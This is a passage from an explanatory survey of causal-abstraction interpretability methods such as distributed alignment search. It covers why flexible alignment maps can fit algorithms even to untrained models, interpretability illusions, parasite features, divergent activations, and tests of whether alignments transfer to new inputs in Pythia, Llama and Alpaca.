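The assumptions are fairly weak, but they can fail. The hand-written network for hierarchical equality violates the requirement that inputs have distinct activations, because its first layer contains only zeros for all four inputs in which both pairs match. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights, by contrast, almost surely give every input distinct activations, if rounding is ignored. The requirement that every answer be reachable can fail in a language model whose last layer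 is too narrow for its vocabulary, because some words can then never be the top prediction. Earlier work suggests this is rare in practice.

### Perfect alignments with untrained models

To test whether gradient descent can find such maps, Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated the DAS experiments with three kinds of map. The first selects individual neurons, the second is linear (an orthogonal matrix, as in ordinary DAS), and the third is a reversible neural network, which is non-linear and can be undone exactly.

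They first trained a small network with three layers of 16 neurons on hierarchical equality, and it reached an accuracy above 99%. With linear maps, the algorithms that store one or both relations fitted much less well in the third layer, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found. This pattern had seemed to show where in the network the two relations can be found, but it disappeared when the map was a ten-layer reversible network, because the algorithms then fitted almost perfectly in every layer.

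For one algorithm, which stores the first item's identity, IIA stayed near 50%, about chance, with all three kinds of map. Further experiments suggested that the activations do contain this information and that the reversible network was too small to use it. Training therefore does not always find an alignment, even though the theorem covers any algorithm.

The same method also worked on untrained networks. In the small network with random weights, the most complex map reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80% for the algorithm that stores both relations. As the network was trained, simpler maps gradually came to match its accuracy.

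The language-model experiments used Pythia, a family of openly available models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to continue texts such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person who acts in the second sentence was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this. Yet with a reversible network as the map, the algorithm fitted the middle layer of every model perfectly when the weights were still random.

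Alignments fitted the two smallest models less well after full training than before it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suspect that these models' activations concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes it harder for the map to extract information. The largest model began to master the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including at random initialisation.

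A model that fails the task can still have a perfect IIA if the test consists of swaps between different inputs. Each swap creates a new combination, and a flexible map can send it to a state that produces the required output. The test then measures what the map can do with the network, and the network's own ability may contribute little. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its own answer, which is why the theorem assumes that the network solves the task.

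These scores come from held-out pairs, but the map failed when tested on names absent from its training data. Sutter, Minder and colleagues think its success on held-out pairs still needs an explanation.

Linear maps gave more plausible results in the largest Pythia model, where their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy during training and came close to 100% only at the end. Sutter, Minder and colleagues are inclined to trust linear maps over non-linear ones, but they say that they cannot justify this preference formally, and they note that even linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy. Allowing only linear maps would also miss information that some networks store non-linearly, such as the recurrent networks that keep a symbol's position in the magnitude of a vector.

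The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who permit only linear maps assume something about how the network stores information, which is part of what the alignment was supposed to reveal, but if they permit any map, they can fit anything. Researchers faced the same problem with probes. They proposed several ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never agreed on one.

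### Implementation without explanation

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before there were neural networks to experiment on. Early accounts of computation held that a physical system implements an algorithm if some mapping takes the system's states to the algorithm's states so that the transitions match. As Geiger, Harding and Icard recount, a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to meet. In the 1990s David Chalmers proposed the stricter condition that the system must divide into parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation.

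Causal abstraction makes that proposal precise by requiring the right answers under interventions. The theorem shows that this requirement alone rules out little if a researcher may choose the parts freely. In the example with sixteen inputs, the "part" that stands for B1 is a coordinate invented to make interventions on it give the right answers.

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond by distinguishing implementation from explanation. A network that fits an algorithm only through an elaborate map may still implement it in a minimal sense, but the algorithm need not explain the network's behaviour. They also warn that lax rules about maps allow too many claims about what a system represents, and they look to generalisation and prediction to decide between such claims.

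This reply preserves the definition of implementation, but if a random Pythia model implements an algorithm for a task it cannot do, then "the network implements this algorithm" is a much weaker statement than most readers would assume. A high IIA then supports the stronger statement that the network relies on the algorithm's steps only if the researcher can also defend the choice of map.

### Swaps that wake dormant activations

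Rotations cannot hold a lookup table, so they avoid the construction in the proof. They are open to a different fault, which Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described in 2023 under the name "interpretability illusion". A network with three hidden units is enough to produce it. The network copies a number x to its output:

u1 = x
u2 = 0
u3 = x
output = 2·u2 + u3

The number reaches the output only through u3. The output does not depend on u1, and u2 is always 0, so its weight of 2 has no effect. The proposed algorithm has a single variable that stores x.

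Suppose a researcher aligns this variable with the direction halfway between u1 and u2. With x = 1 as the base and x = 3 as the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). Their components along the chosen direction are 1/√2 and 3/√2, and replacing the first with the second adds 1 to both u1 and u2. The activations become (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2·1 + 1 = 3, as the algorithm predicts.

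The same calculation works for any two numbers, so the IIA is 100%. However, the swap leaves u3, the only unit the network uses, unchanged. The swap takes the difference between base and source from u1, which has no effect on the output, and passes it on through u2, which is dormant when the network runs normally.

As Sutter, Yao and colleagues explain in *Parasite Features* (2026), Makelov and colleagues consider such alignments unfaithful because they exploit directions that the output ignores. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a good alignment can do this too. For example, a network might have two hidden units, u1 = x and u2 = 0, and output u1 + u2. Since u1 carries x, swapping it is the right intervention. The output depends on the sum of the two units and ignores their difference, but swapping u1 changes both, so a sound swap can move the activations partly in a direction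 that the output ignores.

The reply shows that a general rule against using such directions would be wrong, but it does not make the swap in the three-unit network any more informative about how x normally reaches the output. In the two-unit network, the swap gives u1 a value that it also takes without intervention, whereas in the three-unit network it sets u2 to 1, which no input does. Satchel Grant and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between harmless departures from a network's normal activations and departures that activate hidden pathways. The dispute is partly about definitions, since both Wu and colleagues and Frederik Hytting Jørgensen and colleagues (2025) argue that whether something counts as an illusion depends on how one defines a cause.

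### Parasite features

A search for abnormal activations would find the dormant unit, but it may miss a parasite feature, the fault that Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe. A parasite feature arises when an alignment joins a direction that separates inputs by some property to an unrelated direction that steers the output. The network can use the steering direction all the time for another purpose.

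One example starts from a language model that correctly makes English verbs agree with their subjects, with "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". A direction in its activations controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A second model is identical except for an extra neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so the second model behaves exactly like the first on every input. A researcher then proposes an absurd algorithm in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

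To put numbers on this, write the activations as (gender, number), with gender −2 for "the man" and +2 for "the woman". Both subjects are singular, so number is −1, and the verb becomes plural when number is above 0. The base is "the man", (−2, −1), and the source is "the woman", (+2, −1). The researcher rotates the axes by 45° and swaps the component along the line on which gender and number rise together:

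base component = (−2 − 1)/√2 = −3/√2
source component = (2 − 1)/√2 = 1/√2

The difference is 4/√2. Moving the base that far along the line adds 2 to each coordinate, which takes it from (−2, −1) to (0, +1), and the model now outputs "are". The subject's gender appears to have changed the verb, although gender has no influence on verbs in this model. The number coordinate is now +1, a value that could easily occur with an ordinary plural subject.

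| Base | Source | Base after the swap | Verb | Algorithm predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | (0, +1) | plural | plural |
| woman | man | (0, −3) | singular | singular |
| man | another man | (−2, −1) | singular | singular |
| woman | another woman | (+2, −1) | singular | plural |

The absurd algorithm fails the test in the last row. Swapping between two feminine subjects changes nothing, so the model gives its ordinary answer, "is", which the algorithm does not predict. In their own experiment on this rule, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained the map to leave the output unchanged when both subjects had the same gender. A parasite feature is harder to detect when the proposed algorithm agrees with the model's ordinary answers, because then all four kinds of swap can give the predicted result.

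The rotation succeeds in this example because the two gender values are far apart. When the base and source have the same number coordinate, a rotation can turn at most half of their difference in gender into a change in number. If the gender values were −0.1 and +0.1, the number coordinate could rise by at most 0.1, and the verb would stay singular.

Other linear maps do not have this limit, because they can read one direction and write to another. A swap of one coordinate has the form

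h′ = h(b) + (r · (h(s) − h(b))) w

where h(b) and h(s) are the activations on the base and the source, r is the direction that the map reads, and w is the direction in which it moves the base. A rotation forces r and w to be the same. A general invertible linear map only requires that r · w = 1. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 10), a gender difference of 0.2 moves the base from (−0.1, −1) to (0.1, +1), and the verb becomes plural again.

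The factor, here 10, cannot be arbitrarily large, because it also amplifies small differences between subjects of the same gender. Suppose the gender values vary by up to 0.05 within each group and the groups are at least 0.2 apart. The factor must then be greater than 5 to flip the verb when the genders differ, and less than 20 to leave it unchanged when they match.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove in general that an invertible linear map can join the two directions whenever the groups are compact enough relative to both the distance between them and the distance to the point where the output changes. A second theorem covers rotations, under stricter conditions on how far apart the groups lie.

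They see the dormant-unit illusion as a special case. The direction that separates the inputs may be one that the model uses for other tasks, and the two directions need not be at right angles. They argue that the combination is unfaithful because the model does not connect the two directions when it runs normally.

### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for parasite features in real models with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They first rotated all the activations at one position in the text, then applied an invertible linear map to only two of the new coordinates, and swapped the first of those two. They know of no other study that uses this kind of map, though others have used more flexible linear maps.

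They first tried to make the subject's gender control the verb in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that handles both gender and number correctly. They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. In most layers, the map strongly shifted the verb in the direction set by the absurd algorithm, and did so more consistently than a rotation did.

Of two other models, only Qwen2-1.5B showed an advantage for the more flexible map. In its best layer, a swap multiplied the odds of the target verb form over the other by about 17 with that map and 8 with a rotation, converting from average changes in log odds. In GPT-2 Medium, the factors were about 12 and 13. Sutter, Yao and colleagues don't settle the reason, but one possibility they mention is that rotations find parasite features in GPT-2 Medium too.

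It is implausible that gender controls verb number, but the second experiment concerns an algorithm that researchers have proposed for a real model. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. A 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods suggests that such a model might add the ones digits, add the tens digits, and use a separate variable to record whether to carry a one. If the base is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which does not, then replacing the base's carry variable with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81.

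In the benchmark paper, rotations failed to align the carry variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues aligned it using the more flexible map, with the best results in layer 20. Three further tests suggest that the flexible map did not uncover a carry variable that rotations were too weak to find.

The researchers first moved the activations for random prompts to points all over the plane formed by the two special coordinates and recorded how the output changed. Prompts with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other, perpendicular diagonal. The gender experiment gave the same pattern. But when they trained a map on ordinary number agreement, which the model does handle, singular and plural prompts lay inside the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

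Next they removed the whole plane from the activations. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% (± 0.13) when they removed random planes. The drop is slightly larger than chance variation would suggest, but tiny for the loss of a step that the model supposedly needs. About 45% of sums have ones digits that add up to 10 or more, so losing the carry should cause many more errors. The test is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. They also could not apply it to the gender rule, because the model never follows that rule.

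In the third and most telling test, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained new maps in the same layer to make the carry variable change the answer by a number other than 10. For every number from 1 to 9, the swaps gave the required answer at least 96.6% of the time. A carry from the ones column adds 10 to the answer, and no sensible method of addition would make it add 3. If a map can be trained to make it add 3 just as easily, success with 10 is weak evidence that the model computes and uses a carry in this way.

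The problem also arose outside grammar and arithmetic, in an experiment where Llama classified the overall sentiment of short reviews containing words such as "excellent" or "awful". The map made the answer depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment. On nouns and adjectives that the map had not been trained on, swapping topics made the target sentiment about 37 times more likely relative to the other, on average.

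The argument that these features are parasitic depends on the two directions being causally independent, which Sutter, Yao and colleagues define only informally. They suggest that directions are normally independent if the two properties are unrelated in the training data, or if moving along one direction does not affect how the other works. Gender and verb number clearly meet the first condition. A carry and the tens digit of a sum do not, because the carry helps determine the digit, so the argument about addition has to rest on the three tests. Even if the tests are right about this alignment, Llama may still compute a carry and store it elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

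### One network, several algorithms

The nine false values for the carry also illustrate a more general problem. For any number n, we can write an algorithm that gives

answer = correct sum + n·(v − c)

where c is 1 if the sum needs a carry and 0 otherwise, and v is the stored carry variable. Without an intervention, v equals c and the answer is correct whatever n is. The algorithms differ only when someone changes v, and then Llama can be made to agree with each of them fairly well through a different map.

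Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that this non-uniqueness is common with the method. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, Méloux's team found that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit several different parts of it. This is not necessarily a problem, because two algorithms can both be true of a network, as with the algorithms that store one or both relations in hierarchical equality. It is a problem when the algorithms are competing explanations, as with a carry worth 10 and a carry worth 3. Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that even if there is only one alignment between a network and an algorithm, it could still be parasitic.

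In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study a narrower question about uniqueness. They assume that an algorithm is already a correct abstraction of some representation, with a separate block of coordinates for each variable. Training a second model, or describing the first one in other coordinates, may give a different version of the representation, and they ask which of these changes leave the abstraction intact.

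Their theorem shows that every abstraction built on the blocks is preserved by any invertible change inside a block, and by moving coordinates to new positions, provided that the researcher keeps track of which coordinates belong to which variable. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction. If DAS assigns eight dimensions to B1, for example, rotating those eight among themselves makes no difference, so only the block as a whole has a fixed meaning.

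Changes that mix blocks can turn an intervention on one variable into an operation on two. In the alternative circuit for hierarchical equality, D1 equals B1 and D2 holds the final answer, which depends on both B1 and B2. Holding B1 at 0 while leaving B2 alone then means setting D1 to 0 and adjusting D2 to whatever value keeps B2 the same, so the effect on D1 and D2 depends on the current input. The two circuits still make the same predictions, but the alternative no longer has a separate part for each original variable. Zaghw and colleagues use a similar example with two binary variables.

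A change outside the safe class can still preserve a particular abstraction. For example, suppose a variable records whether two binary coordinates differ. Flipping both coordinates whenever a third is 1 mixes the blocks but does not change the variable, because the two flips cancel out.

In a small experiment on artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions on whole blocks from one trained model to another, and the effects stayed approximately the same. The theorem supports this kind of comparison between models, but it assumes the abstraction is correct, so it can't be used to distinguish a faithful alignment from one that works through a parasite feature.

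## Why transfer to new inputs is taken as evidence of reliance

An alignment can have a perfect IIA on the inputs used to find it and still misdescribe the model. One way to check for this is to keep the alignment map fixed and repeat the interchange interventions on new inputs. If IIA stays high, the alignment transfers, and researchers often count this as evidence that the model relies on the aligned mechanism.

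### The argument

An alignment found on a narrow set of inputs can be wrong, as the model that makes verbs agree with their subjects shows. Its activations are again written as (gender, number), and it produces a plural verb whenever number is above 0. A researcher might look for an alignment using only "the man", at (−2, −1), and "the women", at (+2, +1). The proposed algorithm correctly has the subject's number decide the verb, but the map places the number variable on the line along which gender and number rise together.

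With "the man" as the base and "the women" as the source, the swap adds 3 to both coordinates, which gives (1, 2). The verb becomes plural, as predicted. The reverse swap also works, so the IIA is 100%. With "the woman", at (+2, −1), as the base and "the men", at (−2, +1), as the source, the same map subtracts 1 from both coordinates, which gives (1, −2). The verb stays singular, although the algorithm predicts a plural. Without intervention, the model produces the correct verb for all four subjects. The alignment worked at first only because every feminine subject in its data was plural.

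The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An alignment found on a narrow set of inputs may owe its high IIA to accidents of that set.
2. A mechanism that the model uses generally also operates on other inputs.
3. Therefore, an alignment that keeps its high IIA on other inputs is more likely to match a mechanism that the model uses.

The conclusion also requires accidental alignments to fail on new inputs more often than genuine ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an alignment is equally likely to be genuine or accidental, and that 80% of genuine alignments transfer. If 20% of accidental ones also transfer, successful transfer raises the probability that the alignment is genuine from 50% to 80%. If 60% of accidental ones transfer, the probability rises only to 57%.

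Geiger, Harding and Icard give the philosophical case for looking at new inputs. They worry that a method such as DAS may find a variable that exists only on the inputs used in the search, a concern they think grows as these methods become more flexible. They doubt that anyone could ask for more than successful interventions if the aim were to explain one fixed set of behaviours. But people usually want an explanation to cover behaviour not yet observed, in tasks without fully defined limits.

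Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who has solved hierarchical equality with shapes and faces and is then given arrows. They conclude that an algorithm can predict what a system will do only if the system can feed new inputs into that same algorithm. They think this is unlikely when the parts a researcher has picked out don't correspond to how the system works. For instance, a coordinate built from a lookup table gives no basis for predicting how the system will handle arrows.

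Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who argued in 2007 that we may say a system represents something only if the supposed representation plays a central part in how the system generalises. They find this restriction sensible, at least for someone who wants to predict unseen cases of a broad task.

The child's success with arrows is behavioural evidence, since nobody has replaced her B2 with its value from another trial. It suggests that she has a general method, but that method might not use B1 and B2.

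### Kinds of new input

Inputs can be new in several ways. The examples below use a task from Wu and colleagues, in which Alpaca must determine whether a price lies in a given range.

| What is new to the alignment | Example | What a high IIA counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of inputs | Other prices and limits of the same kind | Memorising individual pairs |
| Words or values | Larger amounts than any used before | Dependence on particular numbers |
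| Combinations | A familiar price with familiar limits that it never occurred with | Confusing two features that went together |
| Wording | The price in Turkish lira, or the question rephrased | Dependence on one sentence pattern |
| Task | Whether a temperature lies in a range | A mechanism that only handles prices |

Geiger, Harding and Icard take an example from Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) in which the currency changes. The change does not affect the comparison, so a model that runs a general algorithm for comparing numbers should still give the right answer.

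The tests become roughly stricter down the table, but a test can expose a coincidence only if it breaks it. In the example with men and women, switching to "the uncle" and "the aunts" might well leave IIA at 100%, because the feminine subject would still be the plural one. "The woman" and "the men" expose the fault at once because they combine gender and number in a new way, even though the noun stems and the kinds of ending or vowel change are familiar.

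Compositional splits supply such combinations systematically. A researcher can find the alignment on one side of a split and test it on the other. Every part is familiar, so a failure cannot be due to a poor vector for a new word. The search procedure that Keysers and colleagues used for CFQ could also produce test sets at several levels of compound divergence from the alignment data, so that a researcher could measure how quickly IIA falls as divergence increases.

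Combinations can be held out of the data used to find the alignment, the network's training data, or both. If the network trained on every combination and only the alignment data leave some out, the test shows whether the map picked out the right activations. If both leave out the same combinations, the test also shows whether the network's mechanism works on combinations that were not in its training data. Researchers usually can't tell which combinations a pretrained language model was trained on, but they always control the alignment data, so they can still test the map.

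It also matters which of the two inputs in an interchange is new. Take the network that tests the second pair with the substitute rule, "both items are 0", and is otherwise correct. If we align B2 with the network's version of it and swap its value, the results are as follows:

| Base | Source | Interchanges with the answer that the correct algorithm predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | All |
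| Missing from training | Familiar | All |
| Familiar | Missing from training | None |
| Missing from training | Missing from training | None |

When only the base is new, the swap replaces the wrong value of B2 with a correct one from a familiar source. A researcher who used new inputs only as bases would therefore report perfect transfer for a network that gets all of those inputs wrong.

### Right and wrong answers, with and without transfer

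A model may answer the new inputs correctly or not, and the alignment may transfer or not, which gives four possible results:

| | The alignment transfers | The alignment does not transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers correctly | The model probably uses the aligned mechanism on both sets of inputs | The model handles the new inputs in another way, or the alignment was accidental |
| The model answers wrongly | The mechanism still operates but gets wrong values, or the map forces the predicted answers | The mechanism does not extend to the new inputs, or the alignment was accidental |

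Correct answers together with transfer give the best support for reliance, but other algorithms may still fit. In hierarchical equality, for example, an algorithm that stores one relation can transfer just as well as one that stores both. The new inputs also need their own baseline, because a swap may change the predicted answer more or less often on them than on the original inputs.

If the model answers correctly but the alignment does not transfer, the researcher can help explain why by learning a second alignment on the new inputs and testing it on the old ones. In the example with men and women, an alignment with the number coordinate alone would work on all four subjects, which would show that the first alignment was at fault. If each alignment worked only on the inputs it was learned on, it would be more plausible that the model treats the two sets differently.

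When a network gives wrong answers but the alignment still transfers, the alignment can help explain the errors. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that gives the wrong label because two different items put its later steps into the state that normally follows from matching items. They find it natural to say that the network misrepresents the items as the same, and that this helps to explain the error. The network with the substitute rule makes the opposite mistake by treating a matching pair of 1s as a mismatch, and the swaps from familiar sources show that its later steps still use B2 correctly.

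One could also describe that network with an algorithm in which B2 records whether both items are 0. This algorithm predicts every answer, including the wrong ones, and its alignment transfers to all four missing inputs. By Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition, it is the algorithm the network strictly implements. Anyone who calls the wrong answers misrepresentations therefore prefers an algorithm that fits less well, perhaps because it is simpler or because the network's training was directed towards it.

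When a model answers new inputs wrongly but the alignment still transfers, a less interesting explanation is that the map may be flexible enough to produce the predicted answers by itself, as happened with the untrained Pythia models. This is likely if IIA on the new inputs is far above the model's accuracy on them and familiar sources are not simply correcting the model's answers on the base inputs.

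Wrong answers without transfer say little about what happens on familiar inputs, where the model may still use the aligned mechanism.

### Genuine mechanisms that stay local

The second premise is about mechanisms that a model uses generally, but some mechanisms apply only to certain kinds of input. A network might use one group of activations to compare shapes and another to compare faces. An alignment with the first group would fail on faces even though it correctly described the mechanism the network relies on for shapes.

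How much a failed transfer counts against an alignment therefore depends on the claim. A failure can refute "this group of activations represents sameness" without refuting "this group represents sameness of shape". Shea's condition favours more general claims, like the first. Geiger, Harding and Icard separate implementation from explanation, so on their view a local alignment can be correct without explaining much. Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by stating before the test which inputs the proposed algorithm should cover.

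A model may also change its method when the inputs change, as a few of Li and colleagues' parenthesis networks did. An alignment that perfectly described their ordinary method could still fail on the unfamiliar strings, because the networks use a different method for those strings.

A bias towards simple solutions should favour general mechanisms, because a general algorithm is often shorter than a list of special cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalise when algorithmic structure replaces memorised solutions in their hidden layers. But neither point guarantees that a network represents a particular variable in the same location for every kind of input.

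A researcher can distinguish a local mechanism from an accident by removing the aligned activations and measuring accuracy on the familiar inputs. A large drop would suggest that the model relies on those activations for familiar inputs, whether or not the alignment transfers to new ones. However, removal can also damage other information in the same activations, and a small drop may mean that another component has compensated.

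### Accidental alignments that transfer

Parasite features are a problem for the claim that accidental alignments fail on new inputs, because they can be both accidental and general. A parasite feature combines a direction that separates the inputs with a direction that steers the output. If both directions work on a wide range of inputs, the combination should too.

For the gender rule, the map that multiplied differences in gender by 10 turns the verb plural whenever the source's gender value is more than 0.1 above the base's, given singular subjects at the same number coordinate. This holds whichever nouns the researcher used to find the map. Likewise, the conditions in the proof by Sutter, Yao and colleagues concern the positions of the activations and the effect of the steering direction, so the same map will pass on new inputs that meet those conditions with the same directions and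 margins.

Their sentiment experiment provides some evidence that this happens in practice. The map was trained on eight nouns for each topic and eight adjectives for each sentiment, and it still had a strong effect with four new words of each kind. A parasite feature can therefore pass a test that uses new words.

All these reviews had the form "The X was Y and Z", so the experiment does not show whether the effect would hold with new wording or a new task. The experiment also measured a change in the odds of the two labels, not IIA. This parasite feature could fail a stricter test if, for example, the topic direction no longer separated the reviews when they were phrased differently. But if it passed, the test would show only that both directions are general, not that the model connects them when it runs normally.

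The false versions of the carry that Sutter, Yao and colleagues used could also provide a baseline for transfer. One could test whether the map for a carry worth 10 transfers to differently worded sums better than the maps for carries worth 3 or 7. If all three transfer equally well, transfer gives no reason to prefer the algorithm with a carry worth 10.

### Familiar inputs, unfamiliar activations

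An interchange can produce activations that no input produces, even if the base and the source both come from the data used to find the alignment. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such activations divergent and argue that they are hard to avoid.

Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping single coordinates between points in a set is certain to produce another point in the set only if the set contains every combination of its coordinates' values. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only boxes with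 sides parallel to the axes have this property.

To measure divergence in real models, they compared activations after an intervention with natural activations for the values the intervention should produce. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set have to move to match the other set. For a baseline, they compared natural activations with each other. They applied the measure to Boundless DAS in the price-range experiment and to two other methods in Llama 3 8B. One of these adds the average difference in activations between two conditions to the activations. The other replaces activations with an approximate reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe activations with a few features. Divergence exceeded the baseline for all three methods.

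Grant and colleagues stress that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong. If later layers respond only to whether a coordinate is positive or negative, for example, an unusual size does no harm. The danger is that unusual activations may produce the predicted answer by a route that the network does not normally use. One of their examples is a network with the output

y = h1 − h2 + ½·h3 + ½·h4

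whose answer depends on whether y is positive or negative. On every natural input, h1 and h2 are equal and cancel out, so only h3 and h4 matter. A swap of h2 alone can nevertheless flip the answer:

| | h1, h2, h3, h4 | y |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Source | 3, 3, −1, −1 | −1 |
| Base, with h2 from the source | 1, 3, 1, 1 | −1 |

The network gives the source's answer, which seems to confirm that h2 carries that answer. Each of the four values is ordinary by itself, but no input makes h1 and h2 differ. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, so the example mainly shows what an interchange can miss.

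The same network shows how divergence can affect transfer. Suppose the base and source above are typical of the alignment data, so h1 and h2 are 1 when the answer is positive and 3 when it is negative. Every swap of h2 then gives the predicted answer. Now suppose the two values are reversed on new inputs. Swapping h2 from the source (1, 1, −1, −1) into the base (3, 3, 1, 1) gives (3, 1, 1, 1), so y is 3, although the algorithm predicts a negative value. Without the swap, the network still answers the new inputs correctly, because h1 and h2 cancel out as before.

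An unnatural intervention can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three possible answers, A, B and C, in which an intervention meant to produce A switches on a unit that is silent on all natural inputs. The intervention succeeds while a context-dependent quantity is below 0.75. Above 0.75, the unit pushes the network towards C, which without the intervention would happen only if the quantity were above 1. Tests in which the quantity stays below 0.75 would not reveal the problem.

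To study the link with transfer, Grant and colleagues made artificial activations with two meaningful coordinates and 16 coordinates of noise. One meaningful coordinate had two possible values and the other had five, which made ten classes. They formed two groups of four classes, one closely spaced and one more widely spaced, and trained a separate classifier on each. Then they learned an alignment on one group and tested it on the other. Over 30 training runs, alignments with more divergence on their own group did worse on the other:

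IIA on the other group ≈ 0.99 − 0.34 × divergence

An increase of 0.1 in divergence goes with a drop of about 3.4 percentage points in IIA, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation between runs. The result supports a connection, but only in a simple artificial setting. The runs used three training objectives, which may affect transfer in ways other than through divergence. The errors around the fitted line are also strongly skewed, so a few poor runs may have strongly influenced the fit. Because each group had its own classifier, the test is closer to transfer between tasks than to transfer between inputs of one network.

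Their remedy is to train the alignment map to keep activations close to natural ones. For each swap, they average the natural activations from inputs on which the algorithm's variables have the values that the swap should produce. They call this average, written h* below, a counterfactual latent vector. If h′ is the result of the swap, the penalty is

½·‖h′ − h*‖² − ½·cos(h′, h*)

The first term grows with the distance between the two vectors, and the second lowers the penalty when they point in the same direction. Grant and colleagues multiplied the penalty by an adjustable weight and added it to the usual loss for Boundless DAS. In the price-range experiment, small weights reduced divergence without lowering IIA. The dataset rarely contained an input with the required values, so they had to generate a suitable text for every swap.

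On the artificial data, they applied the penalty separately to the part of the activations aligned with each variable and dropped the usual loss. In a test with held-out classes, this version had a divergence of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary training, and both had IIA above 99%. The new version also had higher IIA when they transferred alignments between the closely and widely spaced groups.

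The penalty might also help against some parasite features. Under the gender rule, giving "the man" the gender of "the woman" moved the activations to (0, +1), whereas "the woman" is naturally at (+2, −1). The penalty would pull the result towards the natural position, where the model outputs "is" but the rule requires "are".

Grant and colleagues caution that hidden routes may remain even after divergence is reduced, and they have no general method for recognising harmful divergence. They recommend that researchers report divergence and test interventions in varied contexts. For transfer tests, it would make sense to measure divergence on both the old and the new inputs. If IIA falls on the new inputs while divergence rises sharply, the intervention may have caused the failure, and the model may still use the aligned mechanism on those inputs.

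## Experiments on whether alignments transfer

Wu and colleagues found an alignment in the language model Alpaca and tested whether it still worked after they changed the numbers, the wording and the answer format of the task. Their experiment became a model for later ones, two of which reuse its search method, Boundless DAS. Later studies have changed other things, such as the names in a sentence, the cities in a question or the grammatical construction.

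### Alpaca and the price range

The instruction told Alpaca to answer yes if an amount lay between two limits and no otherwise. Amounts ran from $0.00 to $9.99. The limits were $2.50 to $7.50 apart, because Alpaca made too many mistakes with narrower or wider ranges. It answered 85% of the questions correctly.

Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms, all of which always give the right answer. For each one they searched seven layers and many positions in the text, and reported the highest IIA:

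| Algorithm | What it stores before the final step | IIA, random rotation | IIA, learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Both limits | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Midpoint | The point halfway between the limits | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Whole range | Both limits, as a single value | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

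Given Alpaca's accuracy, a good alignment should score about 0.85 here. The algorithms that store comparisons reached that level, but the midpoint algorithm covered only 40% of the distance from its baseline to 0.85, and the whole-range algorithm 48%. The comparisons were also clearly localised, with high IIA around the tenth layer, shortly after the amount, and again at the last position before the answer. Each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the dimensions.

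Wu and colleagues then tested whether the alignments transferred. To test new limits, they learned a rotation for the lower-limit algorithm with a constant range of $5.49 to $8.49, then kept the rotation fixed and changed the range to $2.51 to $5.51. About 30% of all amounts, such as $4.00, lie between the old and new lower limits. A rotation that only picked out amounts above $5.49 would give the variable the wrong value for all of these.

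The other two tests used the both-limits algorithm. In one, Wu and colleagues put short passages written by GPT-4 in front of the instruction, which also moved the relevant words to later positions. In the other, they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

| What was new | Alpaca's accuracy on the new inputs | IIA before | IIA after | Correlation with the original pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
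| Limits | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Text before the instruction | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Answer words | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The last column compares IIA across layers and positions with the pattern in the main experiment. It is useful because each IIA in the table is the maximum over all locations. The best location on the new inputs could in principle be a different one, but correlations this high make that unlikely to explain the results. (The paper's text gives drops of 2% and 1% for the last two tests, although its table implies 3 percentage points for both.)

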